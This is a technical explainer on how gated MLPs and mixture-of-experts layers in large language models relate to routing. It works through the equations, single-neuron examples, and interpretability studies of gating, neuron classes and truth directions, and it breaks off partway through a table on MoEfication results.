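# Routing by gated and mixture-of-experts MLP blocks in large language models

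## What do attention and MLP blocks do, and what counts as routing?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most such models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network (FFN). In the usual account, attention routes information from one token to another, and the MLP processes the information that arrives.

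That account developed around models with plain MLPs. Most current models use gated MLPs, mixtures of experts, or both, and these blocks contain parts that select which computation a token receives. In a mixture of experts, that part is called the "router". So it is no longer obvious that only attention does routing. Whether it does depends partly on what "routing" means, since the word covers several different operations, and partly on how trained models work.

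### One layer of a transformer

An embedding table turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (several thousand in a large model). The model keeps one such vector for every token position, and each attention or MLP block adds its output to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

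$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention goes first, and the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Over all $L$ layers, the final stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added along the way:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right).$$

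An unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the final vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which give the prediction. The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For any one input, it acts roughly like a fixed linear map times a single number, so the additive picture still holds.

In this design, a block in layer 3 can affect a block in layer 10 only through what it adds to the stream, either directly or by way of the blocks in between.

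An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. From the stream at each position $t$, a head computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$, using learned matrices. It then adds to position $t$ the vector

$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}.$$

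$A_{t,t'}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$, and the weights for each $t$ sum to one. The restriction to $t' \le t$ applies in models that generate text from left to right, where a token cannot draw on later ones. The attention term moves the value from position $t'$ to position $t$, and it is the only term in a standard layer with two position indices.

A plain MLP block adds

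$$\Delta h_t = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ projects the stream into a wider space, whose coordinates are the block's neurons. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix $W_2$ then projects the result back to the width of the stream.

A gated MLP has two input projections where the plain one has one:

$$\Delta h_t = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(f(W_{\mathrm{gate}} h_t) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}} h_t)\right).$$

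The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication neuron by neuron. The term $f(W_{\mathrm{gate}} h_t)$ is the gate branch and $W_{\mathrm{up}} h_t$ is the value branch. The block is a SwiGLU if $f$ is the Swish function (a number times its own sigmoid) and a GeGLU if $f$ is the similar GELU function. Because the block multiplies the two branches, a gate value near zero can nearly switch a neuron off for one token, and the same neuron can be on for the next.

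A mixture of experts, or MoE, replaces the single MLP with $N$ of them. In the common version, which Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, sets out, a router gives each expert $E_i$ a score $s_i$ for the current token, usually through a linear map of $h_t$. Only the set $\mathcal{K}$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts runs:

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\, E_i(h_t), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \exp(s_j)}.$$

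Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. Only the first two run for this token, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Many designs add shared experts that run for every token. Each expert is an MLP, often a gated one, so a router can pick the expert while the gate branch inside that expert scales its neurons.

### How common gates and experts are

Gated units have largely replaced the ReLU and GELU blocks of early transformers, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLP blocks more efficient. SwiGLU is the most common form, used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Designers adopted gates because they improved performance, but that improvement may have little to do with routing. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to faster training. Their mathematical analysis of two-layer networks finds that the gate makes the optimisation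 problem better conditioned, and in their experiments the gap between training and evaluation loss is about the same with or without gates.

Developers use mixtures of experts because they let the number of parameters grow without a matching growth in the computation per token. Most large models with published designs now use them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a curated online catalogue, has cards for 29 models dated from 10 September to 23 November 2026. Of these, 24 use experts, and the other five have 33 billion parameters or fewer. The catalogue is not a random sample, since some entries are retrained versions of others and models with secret designs cannot appear in it, but the tendency is still clear.

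The selection has also become much finer. Mixtral, an early open MoE model, ran 2 of 8 experts for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, runs 16 of 896, plus two shared experts. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 sparse models, which use between 2.9% and 20.8% of their parameters on each token. Most of the network is therefore unused for any given token, and a small linear map inside the MLP layer determines which part is used.

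### The usual division of labour

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) states the standard view that attention heads are "sophisticated routers" carrying information across residual streams, while MLP blocks compute within a single token's stream. These two claims have separate histories.

The idea that attention routes information draws heavily on work on induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. A "previous-token" head in an early layer writes into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of C now contains information about B. In the next layer, an induction head at the final B forms a query that matches this information, attends to C and copies it forward. Removing such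 heads damages the model's ability to continue repeated patterns. This is routing in a strong sense, and researchers can follow every step of it. But Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs, so it could not show what part MLPs play in routing. The mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge.

The MLP half goes back to 2021, when Geva and colleagues proposed reading the MLP as a key-value memory. The output of the block is a weighted sum,

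$$\Delta h_t = \sum_i k_i\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of the output matrix (a fixed "value vector", not to be confused with the values in attention) and $k_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. On this reading, the input pattern that excites the neuron is the key to a stored entry, and $v_i$ is the content that the block adds to the stream when the key fits. Later work supported the idea. Dai and colleagues found neurons in the language model BERT whose activity correlated with the expression of particular facts, and Geva and colleagues showed that individual value vectors in GPT-2 promote recognisable concepts, though about half of the vectors matched no concept that anyone could identify.

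Those models had no gates. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the memory account for gated MLPs, where each value vector's activation is a product, $k_i = f(w_{\mathrm{gate},i} \cdot h)\,(w_{\mathrm{up},i} \cdot h)$. They then looked for value vectors whose activation was reliably highest or lowest when a model read the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Most vectors did no better than chance, but a small minority did far better. When the best vectors were projected onto the vocabulary, they showed no visible connection with truth. So the formula carries over to gated models, but it is less certain that each entry in the "memory" has a readable meaning.

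Recent experimental support comes from Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. In one trained GPT-style model, they suppressed what attention brings in from the context at every layer from a chosen one upward. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, though the effect varied widely between tokens. They conclude that attention first integrates the context and that MLPs then mainly refine each token locally. This evidence comes from a single model and bears more directly on when attention matters than on what the MLPs do. Suppressing attention cannot show whether the remaining refinement is one uniform process or a choice among many.

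Even proponents of the division between attention and MLP blocks qualify it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that an attention head also transforms what it carries, through $W_V$ and $W_O$, and can recall stored information in doing so. They treat MLPs as the main site of such work because MLPs hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters. They also compare the MLP to a switchboard and describe its activation function as a gate. This routing language also fits the account of MLPs as memories, because a memory that returns only some of its entries is selecting among them.

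### Three operations called routing

*Token-to-token routing* means moving information from one position to another, so that what a block adds at position $t$ depends on the stream at some other position $t'$. The induction head does this when it copies C forward.

*Computation selection* means choosing which neurons or experts act on a token. This choice changes the function the block applies to the token, while the token stays in its position. An MoE router selects explicitly, because only the top $k$ experts run. A gated MLP computes every neuron and selects by degree, scaling how much each one contributes.

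*Attention steering* means writing to the residual stream in a way that changes where later heads attend, or how much they contribute. The attention formula shows how this is possible. Suppose an MLP block adds a vector $m$ at position $t'$. Leaving normalisation aside, a later head that reads the stream there computes the key $W_K(h_{t'} + m)$ instead of $W_K h_{t'}$, and its score for that position, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$, changes by

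$$q_t \cdot W_K m.$$

If two earlier positions had equal scores and equal weights of 0.5, raising one final score by 2 shifts the weights to about 0.88 and 0.12. An MLP can also cause this shift by altering the query at position $t$, and it can change how much the head delivers without changing the weights by altering the value vector. In each case, the head moves information between positions, and the MLP only influences how it does so.

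### Why an MLP cannot move information between positions

The formulas for the plain MLP, the gated MLP and the top-$k$ MoE layer use the stream at only one position, $h_t$. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, use the sentences "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" as examples of stored knowledge. To show what follows from using only $h_t$, we can cut each sentence before its last word, leaving the prompts "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in", and treat each word as one token.

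The prompts "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" differ only at the first position. Both have the token "in" at the last position, so both start from the same vector there. Without attention, an MLP block at that position receives the same input for both prompts and must give the same output. A gated MLP computes the same gates, and an MoE router computes the same scores, so the same experts run with the same mixing weights. Adding more MLP blocks does not help, because each receives identical inputs from the one before. The model must therefore give "France" the same probability after both prompts, whatever its parameters are.

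The MLPs at the first position can add to "Paris" everything the model has stored about the city, but without attention that information stays there.

If one attention head precedes the MLP, the head at "in" can attend to the first position and copy something from it. The MLP at "in" then receives different inputs for the two prompts and can respond with different neurons or different experts. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind can be enough. In their construction, one head extracts the sentence pattern and another extracts the subject, the router uses the pattern to pick an expert, and the expert looks up the answer. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When the choice of expert reflects an earlier token, the information about that token has come through attention.

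There are some exceptions. In the "expert-choice" scheme that Li describes, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from a whole batch, so a token may gain or lose an expert depending on the other tokens in the batch. A cap on the number of tokens per expert can have the same effect when the surplus tokens go unprocessed. In such systems, the output at "in" could differ between the two prompts without any attention. However, the allocation rule, not the MLP function, creates this dependence between positions, and it carries over only the result of the competition for places. Li also notes that joint allocation schemes are less suited to token-by-token generation and have not replaced top-$k$ selection in language models.

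Some recent models also use components other than attention to move information between tokens. Several models in Raschka's catalogue replace most attention layers with recurrent ones such as Mamba-2, and one applies short convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, to the output of its MoE layers. The MLPs themselves still don't move information between tokens.

### How researchers test what a component does

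A *component-level explanation* assigns a function to a whole head, MLP block or expert. Barez and colleagues give the example "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris" and caution that such a statement may identify a real causal path but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80% of its variance.

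Most of the evidence for explanations of this kind comes from three measurements. For the earlier prompt "Paris is in", we define the measure of success $M$ as the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Spain". We suppose that $M$ is 4 in the intact model (the numbers here are invented).

*Ablation* means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and measuring what changes. If ablating one MLP block lowers $M$ from 4 to 1.5, the block's effect is 2.5.

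*Activation patching* replaces the component's output on one prompt $x$ with its output on another, here "Madrid is in", and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of a component $S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ is the substituted activation. If $M$ drops to −1, so that the model now prefers "Spain", the component carries information that separates the two cities. Ablation follows the same formula with a neutral $\tilde h_S$.

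*Direct logit attribution* measures each component's contribution to the logits without intervening on the model. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logits are also a sum with one term per component, up to the last normalisation. A block that adds $\Delta h$ at the last position contributes $(w_{\mathrm{France}} - w_{\mathrm{Spain}}) \cdot \Delta h$ to the difference between the France and Spain logits, where the $w$ are rows of $W_U$.

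The measurements can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. Suppose the MLP block with an ablation effect of 2.5 has a direct share of only 1. The other 1.5 then comes from what later blocks did with its output, perhaps from a head that attended to a different token because of it. A block that did nothing except steer attention could have a direct share of zero and still be indispensable. (Ablation and patching have troubles of their own in MoE models, where changing one component can change which experts run afterwards.)

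### What remains open

The formulas for a gated MLP and a top-$k$ MoE layer show that neither can perform token-to-token routing on its own. They allow computation selection and attention steering but do not guarantee either, so experiments are needed to show that these occur. For example, a router could satisfy the MoE equation while sending tokens to interchangeable experts, in which case its choices would make no meaningful difference. Selection matters only if different tokens receive different computations and the output changes when they receive the wrong ones. Steering matters only if a change in what an MLP block writes alters later attention, and through it the prediction.

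The question is which of these functions gated and MoE blocks perform in trained models, and how much of a model's behaviour depends on them. The answer will determine how far the formula "attention routes, MLPs compute" holds. It may be accurate only as a statement about the movement of information between positions, or it may still be a sound guide to which component is responsible when a model gets something right.

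## How does a gated MLP select what to compute?

A single neuron is enough to show how the gate branch of a gated MLP can perform computation selection.

### One neuron, step by step

A neuron in a SwiGLU block has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide: gate weights $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$, value weights $w_{\mathrm{up}}$ and output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}$. Let $x$ be the normalised stream at one token position. The computation has five steps:

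1. The gate weights give a gate score, $a = w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x$.
2. The SiLU function (another name for Swish) turns the gate score into a gate factor, $g = a\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid.
3. The value weights give a value score, $u = w_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x$.
4. The product of the two is the neuron's activation, $k = g\,u$.
5. The block adds $k\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream.

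Suppose the value score is 2. With a gate score of 4, the sigmoid is about 0.98, the gate factor about 3.93 and the activation about 7.86. With a gate score of −4, the sigmoid is about 0.02, the gate factor about −0.07 and the activation about −0.14. The neuron has the same value score in both cases, but its write to the stream is 55 times smaller when the gate is closed. Changing the sign of the value score changes the sign of the write:

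| | Value score 2 | Value score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate score 4 | 7.86 | −7.86 |
| Gate score −4 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

So if $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ raises the logit of "are" and lowers that of "is", the same neuron can push the prediction toward either word. The gate also scales the activation. A gate score of 8 doubles the activation to about 16, since SiLU is nearly the identity for large positive numbers. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a closed gate passes on at most about 0.28 times the value score, with its sign reversed.

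A whole block does this for thousands of neurons at once. If we collect their gate factors in a vector $g$ and hold them fixed, the rest of the block is an ordinary matrix applied to $x$:

$$\Delta h = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x.$$

A token with different gate factors gets a different matrix. This is the precise sense in which a gate branch can select a computation.

A plain neuron has only one score. With ReLU, the direction that turns the neuron on also fixes how strongly it fires, and the neuron can add its output weights to the stream but never subtract them. GELU allows slightly negative activations, down to about −0.17, and otherwise behaves in much the same way. Neither can multiply two separate readings of the stream, or let one reading determine whether another counts. A plain block can approximate such products only by combining several neurons. (Plain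 neurons do switch on and off, so they have a kind of implicit gating too.)

### How trained models use their gates

Trained neurons largely follow the pattern in the table. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that neuron activations in Gemma 3 4B, which has gated MLPs, cluster tightly around zero, with occasional large values of either sign. Nearly all the large values occur when the gate score is positive, and the value score determines their sign. Across 300 neurons sampled from three layers, the effective input direction for strong activations lies mostly along the gate weights, so whether a neuron fires strongly depends mainly on its gate.

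Trained models also rely on the gate's ability to scale. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models lowers performance at both model sizes. Performance would have dropped less if the gate acted only as an on-off switch. However, models can learn to work without large gate values. The same paper introduces MemGLU, a gate whose response peaks at a score of about 0.88 and then declines, and models trained with it from the start learn about as well as SwiGLU models.

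A gated neuron can still activate when its gate is nominally closed, meaning that its gate score is negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, counts how often each neuron in OLMo-7B-0424 showed each of the four sign combinations of gate and value scores over 20 million tokens of text. One neuron in the final layer has output weights that promote the word "again". Its gate and value weights are similar, so the two scores would be expected to share a sign, but in 67.7% of cases the gate score was positive and the value score negative, typically before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both scores were negative in 17.3% of cases, and the neuron's behaviour is easiest to interpret in these. Two negative scores give a small positive activation, and the largest of these activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next word,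 for instance after "once".

This is one neuron, but it shows the danger of the common assumption that only positive scores carry signal. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) traces this assumption to ReLU models, where it is true, and argues that researchers applied it uncritically to models with smooth activations.

In a language model, it is hard to test whether gates make neurons more selective, because nobody knows in advance which computations a neuron should separate. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial data in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. The inputs came from 25 clusters, and the correct output in each cluster depended on a different direction of the input. They trained networks with one hidden layer, picked out the neurons whose weights had aligned with a single cluster, and measured how much of each neuron's squared activation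 came from its own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

| Neuron type | Average share from own cluster |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.65 |
| ReGLU (ReLU with a gate) | 0.95 |
| GELU | 0.44 |
| SwiGLU | 0.67 |

The gated neurons fired more exclusively than the plain ones. Part of the gap may come from how the neurons were chosen, because a gated neuron counted as aligned only if its gate and value weights both pointed to the same cluster, a stricter condition. The plain neurons also scored far above 0.04, so selection does not require a gate, though a gate appears to sharpen it.

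### How far the likeness to attention goes

A gate score measures how well a token matches a stored pattern, much as an attention score measures how well a query matches a key. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, make the comparison exact by writing both blocks in the same symbols. For one token with query $q$, attention and SwiGLU compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\mathrm{SiLU}(qK^\top)\odot qU^\top\right)V.$$

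In the SwiGLU expression, $q$ is the token's own stream, and the rows of $K$, $U$ and $V$ are the neurons' gate, value and output weights, respectively. The MLP has therefore been described as "attention over parameters". This comparison led to a design that splits the MLP into parallel heads, as attention does, and a refined version reached a lower loss than SwiGLU in models from 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

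An earlier result goes in the opposite direction and builds MLP neurons out of attention heads. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, use a head with an internal dimension of one. They restrict each token to attending to two things, itself and a fixed "bias" token. Let $s$ be the score that an ordinary SiLU neuron would compute from the token. The head gives the token itself an attention score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-s$, so the softmax assigns the token a weight of

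$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-s}} = \sigma(s).$$

The value at the token is $s$ and the value at the bias token is 0. The head's output is therefore $s\,\sigma(s)$, which is exactly $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$. For $s = 2$, the token gets a weight of 0.88 and the head returns 1.76. Each head replaces one neuron, so a block with thousands of neurons needs thousands of heads.

The proof covers SiLU neurons exactly and ReLU and GELU neurons approximately, but it does not cover SwiGLU. If the head has separate weights for its scores and its values, it returns $\sigma(a)\,u$, the output of an older gated unit with a sigmoid gate. SwiGLU computes $a\,\sigma(a)\,u$, so the head's value would have to be $a\,u$, a product of two linear functions of the residual stream. A single head of this kind cannot produce that product because its values are linear in the stream.

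Although the MLP is mathematically similar to attention, it does not route information between tokens. In attention, the keys come from the other tokens in the current text, so they change with every text and a match can bring in information from another token. An MLP's keys are weights fixed by training, so a match retrieves something stored in the model. Huben and Morris's heads have the same limit, because their mask hides every other token.

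The MLP also has no softmax, so its neurons do not compete. Raising one attention score lowers the weights on the other tokens, but raising one neuron's gate score doesn't change the gate factors of the other neurons at that position, so any number of gates can be open at once. Zhang and colleagues trained models that replaced the SwiGLU block with softmax attention over learned keys and values. With the same number of parameters, these models performed much worse at both sizes they tried. The replacement also removed the multiplication by a value score and changed the arrangement into heads, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

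### Six classes of gated neuron

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and writes the result in a third direction. The relation between these three directions can indicate what the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by this relation, using only the weights. They compute the cosine between pairs of weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is at least 0.5.

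Only the size of the cosine between the gate and output weights matters, because reversing the signs of both the value and output weights reverses the sign of this cosine without changing the neuron's behaviour. The value–output cosine can be positive, negative or near zero, and the gate–output cosine can be large or small in size, which gives six classes. The last column shows how the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B-0424 divide among them.

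| Class | Value–output cosine | Gate–output cosine (size) | Effect when the gate is open | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | large | strengthens the direction that both branches read | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | small | strengthens what the value branch reads, if a separate gate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | negative | large | weakens the direction that both branches read | 0.2% |
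| Conditional depletion | negative | small | weakens what the value branch reads, if a separate gate condition holds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | large | adds or subtracts the gate's direction in proportion to the value score | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | small | writes a direction that neither branch reads | 54.6% |

Their running example is a residual stream that already favours "review" as the next word. An enrichment neuron for that word strengthens this prediction, and a depletion neuron weakens it. A conditional enrichment neuron might have gate weights that respond to "a verb comes next", so it would strengthen "review" where a verb is expected and barely affect it elsewhere. This would be a literal case of computation selection, since one feature of the token determines whether the model performs an operation on another feature.

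Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the median value–output cosine starts positive and ends negative. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write a direction close to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichers. The few such neurons in the late layers tend to be depletion or proportional-change neurons. Gerstner and Schütze propose that earlier layers add related content to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", while the last layers remove what the prediction doesn't need. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

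Two random directions in OLMo's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the enrichment pattern, a value–output cosine above 0.5 in a third of all neurons, must come from training. Most neurons in all 12 models also have a near-zero cosine between their gate and value weights, but random weights would too, so this does not show that training made the gate a separate condition.

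The case studies give a further reason for doubt. One conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well", for instance after "Oh". Its gate weights also respond to "well" rather than to an independent condition, and the neuron counts as conditional only because its gate–output cosine of 0.41 falls below the threshold. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking". It is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close to a third. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1,1). If both branches used (1,0), the neuron would activate positively on half the plane. With (1,0) for the gate and (0,1) for the value, it does so only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. The gate then makes the neuron more precise about one concept, and the value branch contributes as much to the selection as the gate does.

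GLUScope's activation counts also show that the higher a neuron's value–output cosine, the less often its gate is open. Neurons that strengthen what they read therefore act on fewer tokens than those that weaken it. The interpretations of individual neurons are less certain than these statistics, because Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that looked interpretable and their main case studies all come from the last few layers, far from the early-middle layers where conditional enrichment is most common.

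### An attention head that opens a gate

A gate can respond to information that attention has moved from an earlier token. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a clear case in Gemma 2B while studying subject-verb agreement. The model must continue with "has" after a singular subject such as "executive" and with "have" after a plural one, even though other words separate the subject from the verb.

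Activation patching pointed to one attention head in layer 13 as the most important at the last position. The main direction of its output there separates singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. A direction found in English sentences also worked in Spanish ones.

Neuron 1138 in the MLP of layer 17 reads this signal through its gate. When the subject is singular, the head's output has a negative dot product with the neuron's gate weights, and the neuron stays almost inactive. When the subject is plural, the output has a positive dot product with the gate weights and a negative one with the value weights. The gate opens and the activation is strongly negative, so the block subtracts the neuron's output weights from the stream. This promotes plural verb forms in several languages other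 than English, such as the Spanish "continúan" and the Italian "avevano".

The example combines two of the operations called routing. The head performs token-to-token routing by bringing the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the gate performs computation selection by switching on a neuron used only for plural subjects.

Neuron 2069, in the MLP of layer 13, receives the same signal differently, with the value branch determining whether it promotes singular or plural verbs. Its value score is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was".

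Ferrando and Costa-jussà have causal evidence for the head's role, but they infer how it affects these two neurons from dot products between its output and the neurons' weights. Other components also contribute to each gate score. They could have tested the mechanism directly by forcing neuron 1138's gate open on a singular subject, but did not.

### Does the gate select while the value branch carries the content?

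The names of the two branches suggest that the gate determines what gets through and the value branch supplies it, but they are not evidence that the branches work this way, especially if gates are popular because they speed up training, as Lyu and colleagues concluded. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of how small language models represent the difference between true and false statements, tests this division directly.

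Vicidomini uses pairs of true and false sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, he subtracts the stream at the final full stop of the false sentence from the stream at the final full stop of the true one. He takes the dominant direction of these differences as a truth axis and measures its quality by the AUC on held-out pairs. The AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher on the axis than a random false one, so chance is 0.5.

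The AUC peaks in the middle layers and then declines, and the MLP blocks contribute to the decline. Zeroing their output in the three layers after the peak raised the AUC on all nine models tested, for example from 0.712 to 0.815 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This effect could come through the gate or the value branch.

For a single pair, the answer can be split exactly. Let $g_T, u_T$ be the gate factors and value scores of all neurons on the true sentence, and $g_F, u_F$ those on the false one. Let $w$ hold each neuron's contribution to the truth axis per unit of activation. Then the difference that the MLP writes along the axis is

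$$w\cdot(g_T\odot u_T - g_F\odot u_F) = w\cdot(\Delta g\odot\bar u) + w\cdot(\bar g\odot\Delta u),$$

where $\Delta$ means the true value minus the false one and a bar means their average. Suppose one neuron with $w = 1$ has a gate factor of 3 and a value score of 2 on the true sentence, and 1 and 4 on the false one. Its activations are 6 and 4, a difference of 2. The gate term is 2 × 3 = 6, the value term is 2 × (−2) = −4, and they add up to 2.

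To test the two branches separately, Vicidomini first replaces the gate factors with their average over the two sentences of each pair, at the last token in the three layers after the peak. The gate is then the same for the true and the false sentence and cannot help distinguish them, while the value branch works as before. A second run averages the value scores instead and leaves the gate unchanged. If averaging a branch raises the AUC, that branch was partly responsible for making truth harder to read.

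| Model | AUC without freezing | Change with gate frozen | Change with value frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.765 | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | +0.113 | +0.103 |

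Freezing the value branch had at least twice the effect of freezing the gate branch in six of the seven models. In TinyLlama the two effects were about equal. With 250 pairs, a single AUC has a sampling error of about 0.022, so some of the gaps are uncertain, but their direction is consistent. The design treats both branches the same way, so if freezing merely disrupted the network, there would be no reason for one freeze to have so much more effect than the other.

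Repeating the test correctly requires averaging the gate after SiLU, because averaging before it reverses the sign of the result. If a neuron has gate scores of 4 and −4 on the two sentences, averaging after SiLU gives a gate factor of about 1.93, which leaves the neuron half open for both. Averaging before SiLU gives a score of 0 and therefore a gate factor of 0, which shuts the neuron off.

The test requires both sentences in a pair to share a gate. It does not apply to Phi-2, whose MLPs have no gate, or to the study's two mixture-of-experts models, where the two sentences may go to different experts.

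Vicidomini considered the hypothesis that the gate caused the decline by opening a different set of neurons. The results count against this, because the value branch accounts for most of the effect. The gate's share was still positive in every model, so the gate also carries some content.

These results do not show that gates select little. The two sentences of a pair share a subject, a template and a final token, so many of their gates probably have similar values. Averaging over the pair keeps that common selection and removes only the part that depends on whether the sentence is true. The frozen gates still pass some neurons and suppress others, and this selection still differs between a sentence about the Sun and one about a novelist. Measuring the importance of the selection itself would require giving a sentence the gate factors of an unrelated one and testing how much of the block's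 function survives.

The mathematics also gives little support to a strict division between selection and content. Once a gate is well open, its factor is nearly equal to its score, so the activation is close to $a \times u$ and exchanging the two branches would change almost nothing. The branches differ when their scores are negative, since a negative gate score nearly silences the neuron while a negative value score reverses its effect. The sign of the value score can matter more than whether the gate is open, as it does for the neuron that chooses between "is" and "are". A list of open gates would show that this neuron is active but not which verb it promotes.

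## Do ordinary MLPs without gates or experts already route?

If a plain MLP already applies different computations to different tokens, then gates and routers only make an existing function explicit. Explanations of older models such as GPT-2 would then also have to account for how the MLP selects computations for each token.

Every plain MLP selects neurons in a weak sense, because two tokens that turn on different ReLU neurons go through different linear maps, as tokens with different gate factors do in a gated MLP. But a network with random weights also does this, with about half of its neurons on for any input. A stricter test is whether only a few neurons matter for each token and whether running the wrong ones makes the output worse.

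### Splitting a trained MLP into experts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) began the search for experts inside ordinary MLPs with *MoEfication*. They studied T5, a family of language models with ReLU MLPs, and found that very few neurons fire at once. In a T5 model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons, and activations were sparser in larger models.

They then converted each MLP into a mixture of experts without changing its weights. They measured how strongly each pair of neurons fired together and put neurons that often did so in the same group of 32. In the 700-million-parameter model, this divided each block's 4,096 neurons into 128 experts. For each block, they trained a small router to predict every expert's total activation from the block's input, and ran only the experts with the highest predicted activation. The converted models kept over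 95% of their original performance while using 10 to 30% of the MLP parameters.

Their comparison of different groupings and routers is more informative than this headline result. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible answers, and on RACE, a reading test with four possible answers per question. Every row except the first uses 20% of the neurons.

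| Grouping of neurons | How the model picks groups | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | runs everything | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| By co-activation | true activations | 89.1 | 80.8 |
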